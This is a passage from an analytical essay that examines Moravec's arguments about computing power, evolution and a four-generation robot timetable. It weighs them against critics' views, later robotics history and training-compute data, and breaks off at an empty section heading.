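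Robot hands fit Moravec's argument less well. In 1999 he described the evidence that would count against it. If greater computing power did not lead to human-level abilities, he wrote, we would someday find skills that robots still lacked even with enough power to match a whole brain. Erdil estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and considers one H100, a GPU used to train and run AI models, similar in raw power. Such chips have been on sale for years, but robot hands are still less capable than human hands.

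A defender of Moravec could reply that the chips are in data centres, not in robots. According to SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think*, developers of language models train the model first and then work out how to run it, whereas roboticists first work out what can run on the robot and then build a model that fits. This may well hold back a robot that has to walk around a house, but it is a weaker explanation for the shortcomings of an arm bolted to a laboratory bench, which can be next to as many chips as the laboratory can afford.

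### Is reasoning cheap?

The argument also assumes that reasoning takes little computing. Early programs supported that premise, but Deep Blue already fit it poorly, and language models fit it much worse. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. One measure of the computing it takes is the number of operations used to train it.

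Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train 26 AI models that control robots handling objects, including only models that researchers had tested on real robots. In August 2025, the trend for the largest of these models was about a hundred times lower than the trend for the largest AI models of any kind.

| Model | Developer | Purpose | Date | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube hand | OpenAI | Robot control | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
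| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Language | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | Robot control | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | Robot control | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Language | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 used about 860 times as much computation as GR00T-N1.5. The largest robot model of 2025 in the data, a video-prediction model that researchers adapted to control a robot, used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/360 as much as Grok 4.

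These figures understate the difference because they include the earlier training on text and images that most large robot models build on. The most computation Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10²³ FLOP, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. However, Epoch AI had to leave out many robot models whose training it could not estimate, including Google's Gemini Robotics, although it found no convincing sign of larger training runs. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and it reported that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

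The figures record how much computing developers used, and the robot models don't yet match human hands, so they don't show that moving a hand takes a hundredth of the computing that reasoning does. Epoch AI notes that many of the best robot models come from the same laboratories that train the giant language models, so access to computers is probably not the obstacle. It says a shortage of robot data, and perhaps the hardware, keeps developers from making good use of more computing. Little had changed a year later. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), robotics laboratories used small models to interpret commands and identify objects, and these were already good enough that larger ones rarely produced better robots.

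Broad reasoning in machines has indeed taken a lot of computation. Erdil estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first thirty years, during which a person learns to see, walk, talk and reason. Training the language model Grok 4 took 50 to 5,000 times as much, and it would still have taken more than the brain if the brain estimate were ten times too low.

Moravec would have had two replies. First, his MIPS figures measured the speed a machine needs to do a task after training, and he expected training itself to need much more computing power. In the 1998 paper he imagined manufacturers training robots on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, then copying the results into every robot. Second, he never thought that broad understanding would need only modest computing resources. In *ripples and puddles* he predicted that reasoning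 programs would keep failing at "comprehensive verbal common sense". What he had told Hanson about terabytes of knowledge describes a modern language model better than anything that existed in 1998.

Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the premise. Solving a problem takes little computing only when someone has already written it down in a few symbols. Broad reasoning and manual skill both take a lot, so the argument from computing power gives no reason to expect either first.

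### Old skills and new ones

The evolutionary argument is meant to explain why the brain is much better at seeing than at arithmetic. For hundreds of millions of years, Moravec wrote, animals survived by finding food, escaping predators, mating and protecting their young. These tasks depended on recognising things and finding the way, so natural selection kept improving those abilities. Calculation made no difference to survival. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have improved it much. Even people with a rare gift for mental arithmetic are only about 100 times as fast as average, while computers are millions or billions of times as fast. Human reasoning is therefore a much easier target for engineers to match than human vision and dexterity.

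The argument from evolution assumes that engineers will find it hard to do what evolution does well. McCarthy rejected this assumption in his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Moravec had argued for neural networks because animals have them. McCarthy called this a fallacy, because engineers can use some designs that evolution could never reach. Wheels are one such design. Speed has mattered to animals for as long as there have been predators, yet a cheap car outruns a cheetah on a flat road. A skill that evolved long ago is hard to match only when engineers have no such shortcut. Nobody has found one for handling varied objects, and the age of that skill doesn't explain why.

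Moravec also used evolution to predict two different orders in which machines would gain abilities. If old skills are the hardest, machines should master them last. In a 1998 paper, he compared human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and the last peaks above water are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. But he also expected robots to repeat the course of evolution, which would put the oldest skills first and humanlike reasoning last.

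He could hold both views because they compare different things. The landscape compares human-level movement with human-level reasoning, while the repetition of evolution compares whole animals, and a robot that sees as well as a fish does not yet see as well as a human. The two views still conflict over a machine that reasons broadly but is clumsy with its hands. Such a machine is consistent with the landscape, but it matches no animal in the evolutionary sequence.

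### Two hundred million years in twenty

In 2003 Moravec estimated when robots would reach human level by comparing their progress with evolution. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's came perhaps 200 million years later. Moravec wrote that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, 10 million times as fast. At that rate, they would need about 35 more years to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry, and would reach human level in about 2038.

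Moravec openly stated that the calculation holds if evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty". McCarthy had already given a reason to doubt this in 1976. Evolution seems to have spent most of its two billion years on very simple life, perhaps on single cells that had not yet developed sex, yet few people would conclude that a bacterium is harder to design than a mammal.

The calculation also gives an odd result for abstract thought. If robots develop 10 million times as fast as animals did, the 100,000 years of abstract thought correspond to less than four days of robot development. Moravec believed that abstract thought was a thin layer on top of much older abilities, but four days still seems too short for mathematics, law and science, which is a reason to doubt the method.

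The calculation also depends on the argument from computing power. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec based the same factor of 10 million on two growth rates. The mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years, while the power of personal computers was doubling every year. When he said that robots had reached the guppy, he mainly meant that their computers had reached about 1,000 MIPS, his figure for a guppy's brain. The article's best example of coordinated behaviour was robot soccer, which he called insectlike.

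Moravec also used evolution to argue that building intelligent machines was possible at all. He told Hanson that natural evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures, so engineers should be able to do it with a feasible amount of trial and error. But even if each experiment took only as much computation as running a housefly's brain for 30 days, at Moravec's estimate of 100 MIPS, the total would be about 2.6 × 10³² instructions, roughly half a million times the computation that trained Grok 4. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a similar conclusion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. They found that computers would need more than another century of regular doubling to match the computation of the entire evolution of intelligence. Engineers can skip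 most of evolution's failures, as Moravec expected, but then the number of failures shows little about how much work remains.

Bostrom and Shulman also considered a selection effect. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, so human existence is weak evidence that trial and error produces intelligence easily. Other animals are better evidence. Shulman points out in slides on the subject that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence along separate lines from an ancestor resembling a flatworm, which suggests that their level of intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. They are not evidence about the final step to human intelligence, which happened once and may have been very unlikely. If it was, human reasoning is new because it was hard to evolve, whereas Moravec took its newness as a sign that it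 is not very difficult.

### Erdil's repair

Erdil thinks that Moravec's explanation captures something important, but that a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is for computers to match. Animals have exchanged simple signals for a very long time, yet computers send each other information far faster than people can. He therefore argues that a skill is hard to match if it is old and if doing it better has strongly increased an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Age matters because natural selection works slowly even under strong pressure. In laboratory bacteria, antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use when the rest of the species is bad at it, so Erdil thinks selection hardly improved it before human culture took off. The reasoning that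 separates people from chimpanzees has been useful but is too recent to meet the first condition.

Erdil admits that he also assumes there were better designs for evolution to find. If evolution reached the best possible eye early on, the next 100 million years would not have improved it. He thinks better designs existed because current AI performs poorly at some of these tasks, though he calls this evidence less than decisive. The reasoning is close to circular, since the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance.

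Erdil also revises Moravec's account of what engineers have to match. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as containing a billion years of experience about the world. The genome is far too small to hold that experience in any detail. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, though three billion letters at two bits each come to 750. On either figure, the connections need at least 100,000 times as much space as the genome has. Evolution can therefore have passed on only a general layout, a way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

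Moravec had noticed the same limit. He wrote in his 1998 paper that an insect's genome is large enough to specify how each of its neurons connects, while a human's is not, and that skills seem to shape the human brain as people learn them. But he did not apply this to his evolutionary argument. If people mainly inherit a good way of learning, a machine that learns less well can compensate with more examples. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a skill earlier if they have plenty of data for it, and also if evolution has optimised it less.

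Adding data to the theory makes it more believable but harder to test. Machines learned to recognise objects years before they could hold a conversation, even though vision is as old and as strongly selected as any human skill. Age and selection alone would predict the opposite order. Erdil can correctly answer that photographs were plentiful, but he gives no way to weigh plentiful data against heavy optimisation, so the theory would fit either order. It makes a firm prediction only when both factors favour the same outcome, as they do for robot hands, which must match an old and heavily optimised skill with little data to learn from.

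Erdil completes his repair with a way to estimate how much evolution has optimised a skill without knowing its history. Strong selection removes differences between people. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but Erdil thinks one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. If people with equal training differ widely at a task, he infers that evolution has done little to optimise it and that machines should manage it sooner. Schaal's index relies on the same assumption.

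He offers this as one clue among several. It fails for easy tasks, because people vary little at those too. Almost every adult plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so by this measure it should be one of the hardest games for a machine. The clue is more useful for tasks at which even the best performers could improve, but it is hard to apply to them because equal training is difficult to arrange when everyone has practised walking for years and very few people have practised algebraic topology for a week.

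### Reasoning on top of older abilities

Narayanan disputes the idea that reasoning is a separate skill with its own evolutionary age, a part of the evolutionary argument that Erdil does not challenge. He writes that reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animal brains have developed over hundreds of millions of years. There may be no skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could learn without those older abilities.

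Moravec partly agreed. In the same passage of *Mind Children* that calls abstract thought a new trick, he wrote that reasoning is effective only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. But if reasoning depends on that older knowledge, how recently it evolved is a poor guide to its difficulty. Moravec avoided the contradiction by treating the reasoning programs of his day as able to work without that support. Narayanan answers that they did so only in closed domains such as chess.

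Narayanan presents his suggestion as speculation. Human reasoning grew out of perception and movement, but a machine may be able to get the same support from another source, as language models partly do from text. McCarthy's remark about design and evolution applies to Narayanan as much as to Moravec.

He also suggests limits on machine reasoning that are unrelated to biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. Nobody can give a program fast, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments, and a medical program is limited by existing medical knowledge. These limits lead to a different forecast from the evolutionary argument. Proving theorems and arguing cases are both too recent for natural selection to have shaped either, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect machines to master one before the other. But a computer can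 check every detail of a formal proof, which it can't do for a closing speech. If feedback is what matters, machines should master mathematics well before law.

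## The forecast of robots rising from lizard to human level

Moravec turned his two arguments into a timetable. If robots' computers grew as animal brains had, but much faster, robots should pass through roughly the same levels of ability. He could then date each level by working out when a robot could carry a powerful enough computer. From 1991 he described four generations of universal robots, about a decade apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human.

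### Four generations in one kitchen

In his 1991 essay, Moravec explained the generations of robots by imagining one that makes beef Stroganoff. The first generation would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". It would follow a fixed sequence of steps. Programmers would write separate software for each chore, such as cleaning a bathroom, weeding a lawn or tuning up a particular model of car. If the robot banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, it would keep banging it. The owner would have to find it another place to work or ask the software company for a fix.

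The second generation's programs would offer alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each alternative would have a weight, a number recording how desirable it was. Other programs would detect good and bad events and adjust the weights of the choices that led to them. A collision would lower the weights, and a quickly finished task or a well-charged battery would raise them. After enough collisions while chopping with its right hand, the robot would switch to its left. Its owner could also train it by saying "good" or "bad", though slowly, as one trains a small mammal.

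A third-generation robot would practice tasks in simulation, whereas a second-generation robot would learn only from mistakes made in the real world. Before cooking, the third-generation robot would run through the recipe many times in a model of the kitchen. Whenever its simulated elbow hit a simulated cabinet, the program would adjust the weights as if the collision had really happened. The robot would then probably get the dish right on its first real attempt.

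Such a simulator would be a huge undertaking. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, thought it would need at least thousands of learned models of simple interactions, such as the probability that a given grip can lift a given object, and a trained recogniser for each kind of object, so that the robot could choose which models to use. By 1999 Moravec wanted the simulation to cover people's preferences and feelings as well. If someone asked a third-generation robot why there were candles on the table, it might consult its model of the house, its owner and itself. It could answer that it had put them there because its owner enjoys eating by candlelight and it enjoys pleasing its owner. But it could discuss only particular objects, people and events around it.

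The fourth generation would add a reasoning program that could abstract and generalise. The simulator would give this program tidy facts that it could not extract from camera pictures itself, such as whether a knife is on the countertop. The simulator would also test the program's inferences on simulated examples, and the robot would reject any that failed. Moravec took this idea from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959. Before trying to prove that two triangles were congruent, Gelernter's program constructed an example with random numbers, measured the triangles, and skipped the proof if they didn't match.

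Moravec's 1993 example of the combination was a robot that hears water running in the bathtub. It adds the flow to its simulation, finds that the simulated tub overflows, and goes to turn off the tap. Nobody has to give it a rule about unattended baths, because a few general principles about water and containers would replace countless separate sentences.

### Reasoning on a separate track

In 1991 Moravec predicted two parallel lines of progress, so this sequence doesn't imply that no machine would reason well until the 2030s. While roboticists worked their way up from perception and movement, he wrote, the conventional AI industry would be "perfecting the mechanization of reasoning". Reasoning programs already matched people in some areas, and he expected them to be "quite superhuman" forty years later, on computers a million times as fast. He based the factor of a million on his observation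 that computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years.

In the last step, engineers would give a robot human-level general intelligence by joining one of these reasoning programs to the robot's model of the world. Moravec repeated the passage in 1993 and in a talk the next year. His 1999 and 2003 articles still included this step but left out his prediction of how good reasoning programs would become on their own, so they give a stronger impression that reasoning as a whole comes last.

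The 1991 version of Moravec's forecast allows for a program without a body that does research-level mathematics, though 2026 is a few years earlier than he predicted. Such programs don't refute him, because in 1991 he did not expect reasoning to come only after robots.

Moravec was wrong, though, about how reasoning programs and robots would depend on each other. He thought reasoning programs would still need small amounts of clear information prepared by people, because camera data would be too voluminous and noisy for them. He expected the robot's simulator to turn that data into information they could use. Many language models now accept photographs directly, and nobody had to build such a robot first.

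Moravec also expected knowledge of the physical world to pass from robots to other programs. In 1993 he predicted that the AI industry would develop programs that understood language by defining words in terms of other words, as Cyc did. Robots' experience would tune the simulators, and developers would then add those simulators to ordinary computer programs to connect words with things, a connection known as symbol grounding. So far, knowledge has mostly passed the other way. Most of the large robot models in Epoch AI's data started from networks that developers had already trained on text and images. Roboticists get much of their machines' everyday knowledge from language-based AI, where Moravec expected such knowledge to be most lacking.

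### How the dates moved

Moravec revised the timetable several times. The table gives his date for each stage, followed by the computing power in MIPS where he stated it. In October 2003 he predicted the last three stages in about 30, 40 and 50 years, which are converted to calendar years here.

| Stage | 1991 | 1994 | 1999 | October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard (fixed programs) | 2000–2010; 1,000 | 2000–2010; 1,000 | 2010; 5,000 | 2020; 10,000 |
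| Mouse (reward and penalty) | 2010–2020 | 2010–2020; 30,000 | no date; 100,000 | about 2033; 300,000 |
| Monkey (simulation) | 2020–2030 | 2020–2030; 1 million | no date; 5 million | about 2043; 10 million |
| Human (reasoning added) | 2030–2040 | 2030–2040; 30 million | 2040; 100 million | about 2053; 300 million |

The 1994 figures come from Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). The 1993 version has the same figures, except that it gives 3 million MIPS for the human stage. This is probably a misprint, because the same essay estimates 10 million MIPS for the brain.

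Moravec's forecast date for the lizard stage moved from 2000–2010 to 2010 and then to 2020. The end of the forecast period was 19 years away in 1991, and the new date was 17 years away in 2003, so the expected wait had shortened by two years in twelve. The dates had stayed the same for most of the 1990s. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt reported that Moravec expected the four generations around 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, which are the ends of his 1991 periods.

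The 2003 versions of the forecast differ slightly. In a July encyclopedia article, *robotics*, Moravec (2003) predicted mouse-level robots within a decade of lizard-level ones, monkey-level robots by 2040 and human-level robots before mid-century. In an October article, he put each stage a few years later. That article also included the comparison with evolutionary time, which put human-level robots at about 2038, some fifteen years before the date it gave for the fourth generation.

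Moravec's dates had moved much further before he began to think in terms of generations of robots. He recalled in 2004 that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take another twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he expected it in 2020 or 2030. Most of this shift came from the budget he assumed, which fell from a few billion dollars to $10,000. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose tenfold in that time, and tenfold again in the 1990s.

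Moravec also raised his estimate of the lizard's computing power, and he kept raising it after 2003. In a 2008 revision of the 1999 article, he increased it from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS but still wrote that universal robots might arrive "by 2010". He also raised the guppy from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS but left the human brain at 100 million. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS by then, twice the 1999 figure for a lizard's brain, yet universal robots had not arrived.

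He may have had good reasons for the new figures, because by 2008 he had several more years of experience with what robots need to find their way around. But he was supposed to be using computing power to predict when the robots would arrive. If he raises the computing requirement when the computers arrive without the robots, any failure of the lizard-stage forecast counts only as a delay.

### What was on sale in 2010 and 2020

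In *Robots*, a set of slides for a talk, Moravec predicted dates for the steps leading up to the first universal robot. By 2005 there would be large industrial markets for a "head" of cameras and software that could be fitted to existing transport and cleaning machines. By 2010 a household vacuum cleaner would map the home, plan its routes and empty its own dust bag. By 2015 larger robots with arms would do several different chores, and by 2020 a human-sized universal robot would do most simple chores.

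The prediction of a robot vacuum cleaner was the most successful of these. In 2008 Moravec described the Roomba as "a simple beast" that moved randomly, sensed only what was next to it and could get stuck in clutter. In 2018 iRobot sold a Roomba that mapped the home and emptied its dust into a larger container, about eight years after the date on the slides. No comparable product with arms was on sale by 2015. In 2020 Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged robot, for $74,500, but buyers used it mostly to carry cameras and sensors around industrial sites. Nothing on sale that year could do most simple chores, or even a few of those Moravec had listed in 1991, such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals from fresh ingredients.

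Moravec tried to start the process himself. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the entrepreneur Scott Friedman had read one of Moravec's early books as a teenager. Years later, Friedman saw a news article about Moravec's work, called him, and asked what Moravec would need to get it done. The two founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh in February 2003. They planned to have their first product, a light cart, available in about a year. A customer would push the cart through a building once, stopping to label the important places, and it could then drive itself to any of them.

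Seegrid eventually sold a "tugger", a vehicle that pulls loads through warehouses and factories. As Moravec described it in 2008, four wide-angle stereo cameras gave the computer about one view per second, and the program picked out a few thousand distinctive patches in each view and estimated their positions in three dimensions. While a person first guided the tugger along a route, the program built a chain of maps from these patches, covering a 30-metre "tunnel" around the route. On later trips it compared what the cameras saw with the maps. Because it combined thousands of uncertain measurements, it could tolerate changes in lighting and objects that had moved.

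This is a much better version of what the Stanford Cart did in 1979, and it worked well enough to sell, but sales grew slowly. Seegrid had sold only a dozen tuggers by late 2007, and Fortune (2015) put the total at about 300 machines, at $100,000 each. In 1999 Moravec had counted 10,000 guided vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks as candidates for conversion. Seegrid reported that its vehicles had driven 3 million miles by themselves by May 2020 and more than 13 million by February 2024.

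Seegrid's record supports one part of the forecast. Moravec had claimed that a robot with a few thousand MIPS could find its way reliably around a real workplace without wires or markers, and his company showed that it could. The tuggers' computers ran at about 5,000 MIPS, the power he had given the lizard stage in 1999. They could follow routes they had been shown but couldn't pick anything up.

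Moravec expected sales of simple robots to pay for better ones, which would sell more widely and pay for robots with arms, until robots could do almost any simple task. More than twenty years after its founding, his company, Seegrid, makes lift trucks that handle pallets as well as move them, which is a step in that direction. But pallets are standard objects with openings made for a fork, so moving millions of them doesn't obviously help a robot handle a wet plate or a tangled cable. Moravec treated chores as a continuous range of difficulty starting with navigation, and his company settled comfortably near the easy end.

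The universal robot had not yet arrived in 2025. Robophilosophy's *The Rise of General-purpose Robots* quotes the abstract of a paper from that February by Oliver Bendel, who thinks such a robot is likely "in the foreseeable future". Bendel expects language models to play a central role in its communication, perception and control. In Moravec's timetable, by contrast, the first generation was supposed to work without general reasoning.

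### Learning and rehearsal, in a different order

Moravec assigned learning by reward and penalty, now called reinforcement learning, and rehearsal in simulation to later generations of robots. Both are now standard methods. OpenAI used both for its Rubik's Cube hand in 2019. A program practised turning a simulated cube in a simulated hand, received rewards for progress, and then controlled a real hand.

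In Moravec's terms, the hand combined the methods of the mouse and the monkey. It could not do the lizard's work of cleaning, fetching and carrying, and was not designed to. Its designers did not have to build a broadly useful robot with fixed programs before building a narrow one that learned. Developers also use rewards to train language models, which have no body and match no animal in the sequence.

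Moravec's 1993 essay partly explains why the order broke down. Moravec expected each technique to appear first on a manufacturer's supercomputer and to move into the robot one generation later. Supercomputers with 100,000 MIPS would do the learning for first-generation robots. Machines with 3 million MIPS would run simulations for the second generation, and by 2025 machines with 100 million MIPS would use theorem provers to write programs for the third. His dates for the four generations are for when he expected robots to carry enough computing power to do these things without a supercomputer.

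OpenAI's robot hand fits the factory half of this scheme, because its simulated practice took place beforehand on a large cluster of computers and only the finished program went into use. Once developers can train robots this way, the power of the computer inside the robot no longer determines when a technique becomes available, and there is little reason for techniques to arrive in the order of animal brains, from lizard to human.

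A language model can also explain why someone might put candles on a table, and guess that the owner likes candlelit dinners, without having handled any candles. The robot in Moravec's example would have known because it had bought, carried and arranged the candles and kept a record of doing so.

### Robot computers against the ladder

Moravec's forecast of computing power was much more accurate than his forecast of robots. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, is advertised as performing up to 2,070 trillion operations per second. If each operation counted as one of Moravec's instructions, that would be about 2 billion MIPS, or twenty times his 1999 figure for a human mind.

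The operations in the chip's advertised figure shouldn't all count as instructions. One of Moravec's instructions might add two ten-digit numbers, whereas the advertised figure counts arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values. The figure also assumes that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. The chip approaches this speed only when it does the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once, as neural networks require. It would be far slower on a program full of decisions and exceptions, like the ones Moravec wrote for the Cart. MIPS is also an imperfect measure, because instructions on different machines do different amounts of work.

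In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec rated specialised chess computers by the power a general-purpose computer would need to imitate them. Under this rule, a chip that runs neural networks would rate highly, because an ordinary computer would have to do its many small multiplications one by one. But the rule measures the work the chip does, and a different method might achieve the same behaviour with less computation.

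Even if only one in a hundred of its advertised operations counts, Jetson Thor has about 20 million MIPS. This is above the monkey stage in every version of the timetable and a fifth of the 1999 figure for a human. In 1994 Moravec expected robots to carry 1 million MIPS in the 2020s. Robot computers are therefore on or ahead of schedule, but no one has yet built the lizard-stage robot that was supposed to need a few thousand MIPS.

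One reason the robot failed to appear may be that the animal names were misleading. Moravec expected the first universal robot to have a lizard's computing power and inflexibility, yet do a human servant's jobs, such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking Stroganoff, which no lizard can do. He assumed that good programmers could make up the difference by writing detailed instructions for each chore. The robot's failure to appear is strong evidence against that assumption. It is weaker evidence against his comparison between computers and brains, which doesn't imply that a lizard-sized brain could do housework.

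### Moravec's own test

In 1999, Moravec wrote that his assumption about computing power would be wrong if robots with as much computing power as a whole brain still lacked some animal or human skills. Researchers would then have to find out what ability brains have that computers lack. He saw no evidence of such a "missing principle", and he repeated the passage unchanged in 2008.

For human manual skill, the condition looks close to being met. Robots still can't handle everyday objects as well as people do, even in laboratories with plenty of H100s, the chips that Erdil compares to a brain. But Moravec set no deadline, and programmers can need time to develop a skill after they get the computers. In 2004 he recalled expecting a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2030, and he expected human-level robots by 2040, so he allowed about ten years for the programming. The H100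 went on sale in 2022, so the same allowance would put the test around 2032 for robots connected to a data centre, and later for robots that must carry their computers with them.

The skill also has to be one that ordinary people have, and someone should name it in advance. Emptying the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen would be suitable, because it requires finding where things belong, handling wet glass, and dealing with whatever is in the way. A single filmed success would not be enough. Moravec had learned from customers that they rejected transport and security robots that went wrong after a month of flawless work, but would forgive a mistake after about six months without trouble. If robots with brain-scale computers still couldn't meet that standard by the early 2030s, his assumption would have failed.

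In the same article, Moravec wrote that mechanical arms "adequate for manual work already exist" and that the missing part was the artificial brain. He therefore gave up the defence that hands with weak motors and little sense of touch would be clumsy whatever controlled them. If robots turn out to need better hands, his assumption about computing power could still be right, but he would have been wrong about the machinery.

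It would be hard to defend Moravec's forecast by blaming a shortage of training data. A small child learns to handle objects without millions of recorded demonstrations. If a robot with as much computing power as the child's brain needs them, then the brain has a better way of learning, which would be the kind of missing ability that Moravec said he saw no evidence for. This ability need not be mysterious, since Erdil's view that evolution gave people an efficient way to learn would explain it.

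Computers are already powerful enough to test Moravec's forecast for simpler animals. In 1999 he estimated that matching a mouse's brain would take 100,000 MIPS, and by 2008 he was reporting desktop computers with half that. By that estimate, robots connected to modern computers have had more than a mouse's brainpower for many years. If they still lack some ordinary mouse skill, perhaps squeezing through a woodpile with food in the mouth, that would be better evidence against his forecast than a shortage of robot butlers, because mice can't do a butler's tasks, such as cooking, either.

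The test covers only whether computing power is enough, not the order in which abilities arrive. Moravec will have passed it if robot hands become as good as human ones in 2031, but his sequence of generations will still have been wrong, because machines could discuss almost any subject before a robot could be programmed for almost any chore. The 1991 version comes closest to what happened because it allowed reasoning to advance separately and sooner. Even then, Moravec expected robots to have a model of the world before a machine could combine reasoning with everyday knowledge.

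## Whether reasoning must be built on perception and movement

Moravec expected that a robot would need a model of the world before it could reason. Whether reasoning has such a prerequisite is a separate question from how difficult it is. Reasoning could take little computing power and still be impossible for a machine that had not first learned to see and move, or it could be very hard and need no body. The arguments from computing power and evolution don't settle whether reasoning depends on perception and movement, so that claim needs its own evidence.

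### Intelligence from mobility

Moravec's earliest evidence came from animals. In his 1984 essay on roving robots, he wrote that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". An animal that moves around keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can kill it, so natural selection favours animals that respond well to surprises. Plants and sponges, which stay in one place, never became intelligent. Most molluscs are shellfish that also stay in place and show little intelligence, but their relatives the octopus and the squid move about and have big brains and excellent eyes.

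This pattern shows which creatures benefit from a brain. An intelligent clam could do almost nothing with its conclusions, so natural selection would not favour intelligence in clams. Engineers have other reasons to want intelligence and will pay for a machine that only answers questions. The pattern in animals therefore does not show that reasoning itself relies on the systems that control movement.

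In 1984, Moravec called the bottom-up route, which starts with animal-like perception and movement and adds reasoning later, the "surest bet" because evolution had already produced intelligence this way, in small steps. He thought the top-down approach, which starts with reasoning, might also succeed and that the two would most likely meet in the middle.

By 2003 Moravec was arguing instead that the symbols in reasoning programs are "meaningless unless interpreted by humans". A medical diagnosis program, for example, needs a doctor to observe the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. A third-generation robot would not need a human interpreter, because its simulator would connect the symbols to physical things.

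The example combines two complaints. The practical one is that the program can't collect its own facts, which a camera or a link to the hospital's records might fix. The philosophical one is that the word "fever" means nothing to the program, however it gets the facts.

### Brooks's layered robots

Brooks went further and thought that robots would need no separate reasoning program. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that an intelligent system must extract all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output don't count. He cited Moravec's argument that mobility and sharp vision are a necessary basis for intelligence.

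Shakey and the Stanford Cart could do nothing until their programs for sensing, modelling and planning all worked together. Brooks instead divided his program into layers, one for each behaviour. Each layer connected sensors to motors and worked by itself, and he improved a robot by adding layers without changing the old ones.

His first robot, Allen, had three layers. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object it came from, with nearer objects pushing harder. It added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction. A reflex in the same layer stopped the robot when something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away quickly. The middle layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes, so that Allen wandered around without hitting anything.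 The top layer picked a distant place and steered towards it, tracking the wheels' rotation to check how far the lower layers had diverted the robot.

An upper layer took control by replacing a lower layer's messages with its own. Each replacement lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the upper layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer's behaviour resumed.

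A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The programs that controlled its behaviours never sent each other messages. One used a laser to find something shaped like a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the object. Another began searching with the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning. When an object broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would grasp the can and retract its arm as if it had found the can itself.

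Brooks (1991) added in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Herbert stored nothing for longer than three seconds. It found its way back with rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and it used different rules depending on how far apart its fingers were. Observers thought it was planning routes. Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times but performed the whole task in only one final demonstration. Its chips worked loose after about 15 minutes on average.

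Brooks summed up the method by saying the world is its own best model. This works well for collecting soda cans, because each step leaves a result the robot can sense. It is harder to see how it would work for planning next month's journey or proving a theorem, since no sensor can detect a future event or the next line of a proof. Brooks admitted he couldn't yet show that his layers would scale to very complex systems. He still expected thought to emerge as robots coped with more complicated surroundings, without anyone programming it in, and he called this "an empirical question".

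Brooks's main reason for thinking that reasoning must be built on perception and movement was evolutionary. He wrote in 1990 that reason, language and expert knowledge were "all rather simple" once a creature could move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He considered the opposite interpretation, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start with them directly, but rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. This comparison only tests which method is better for moving a robot around, so it provides little evidence about a machine that never has to move.

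### Maps and computing power

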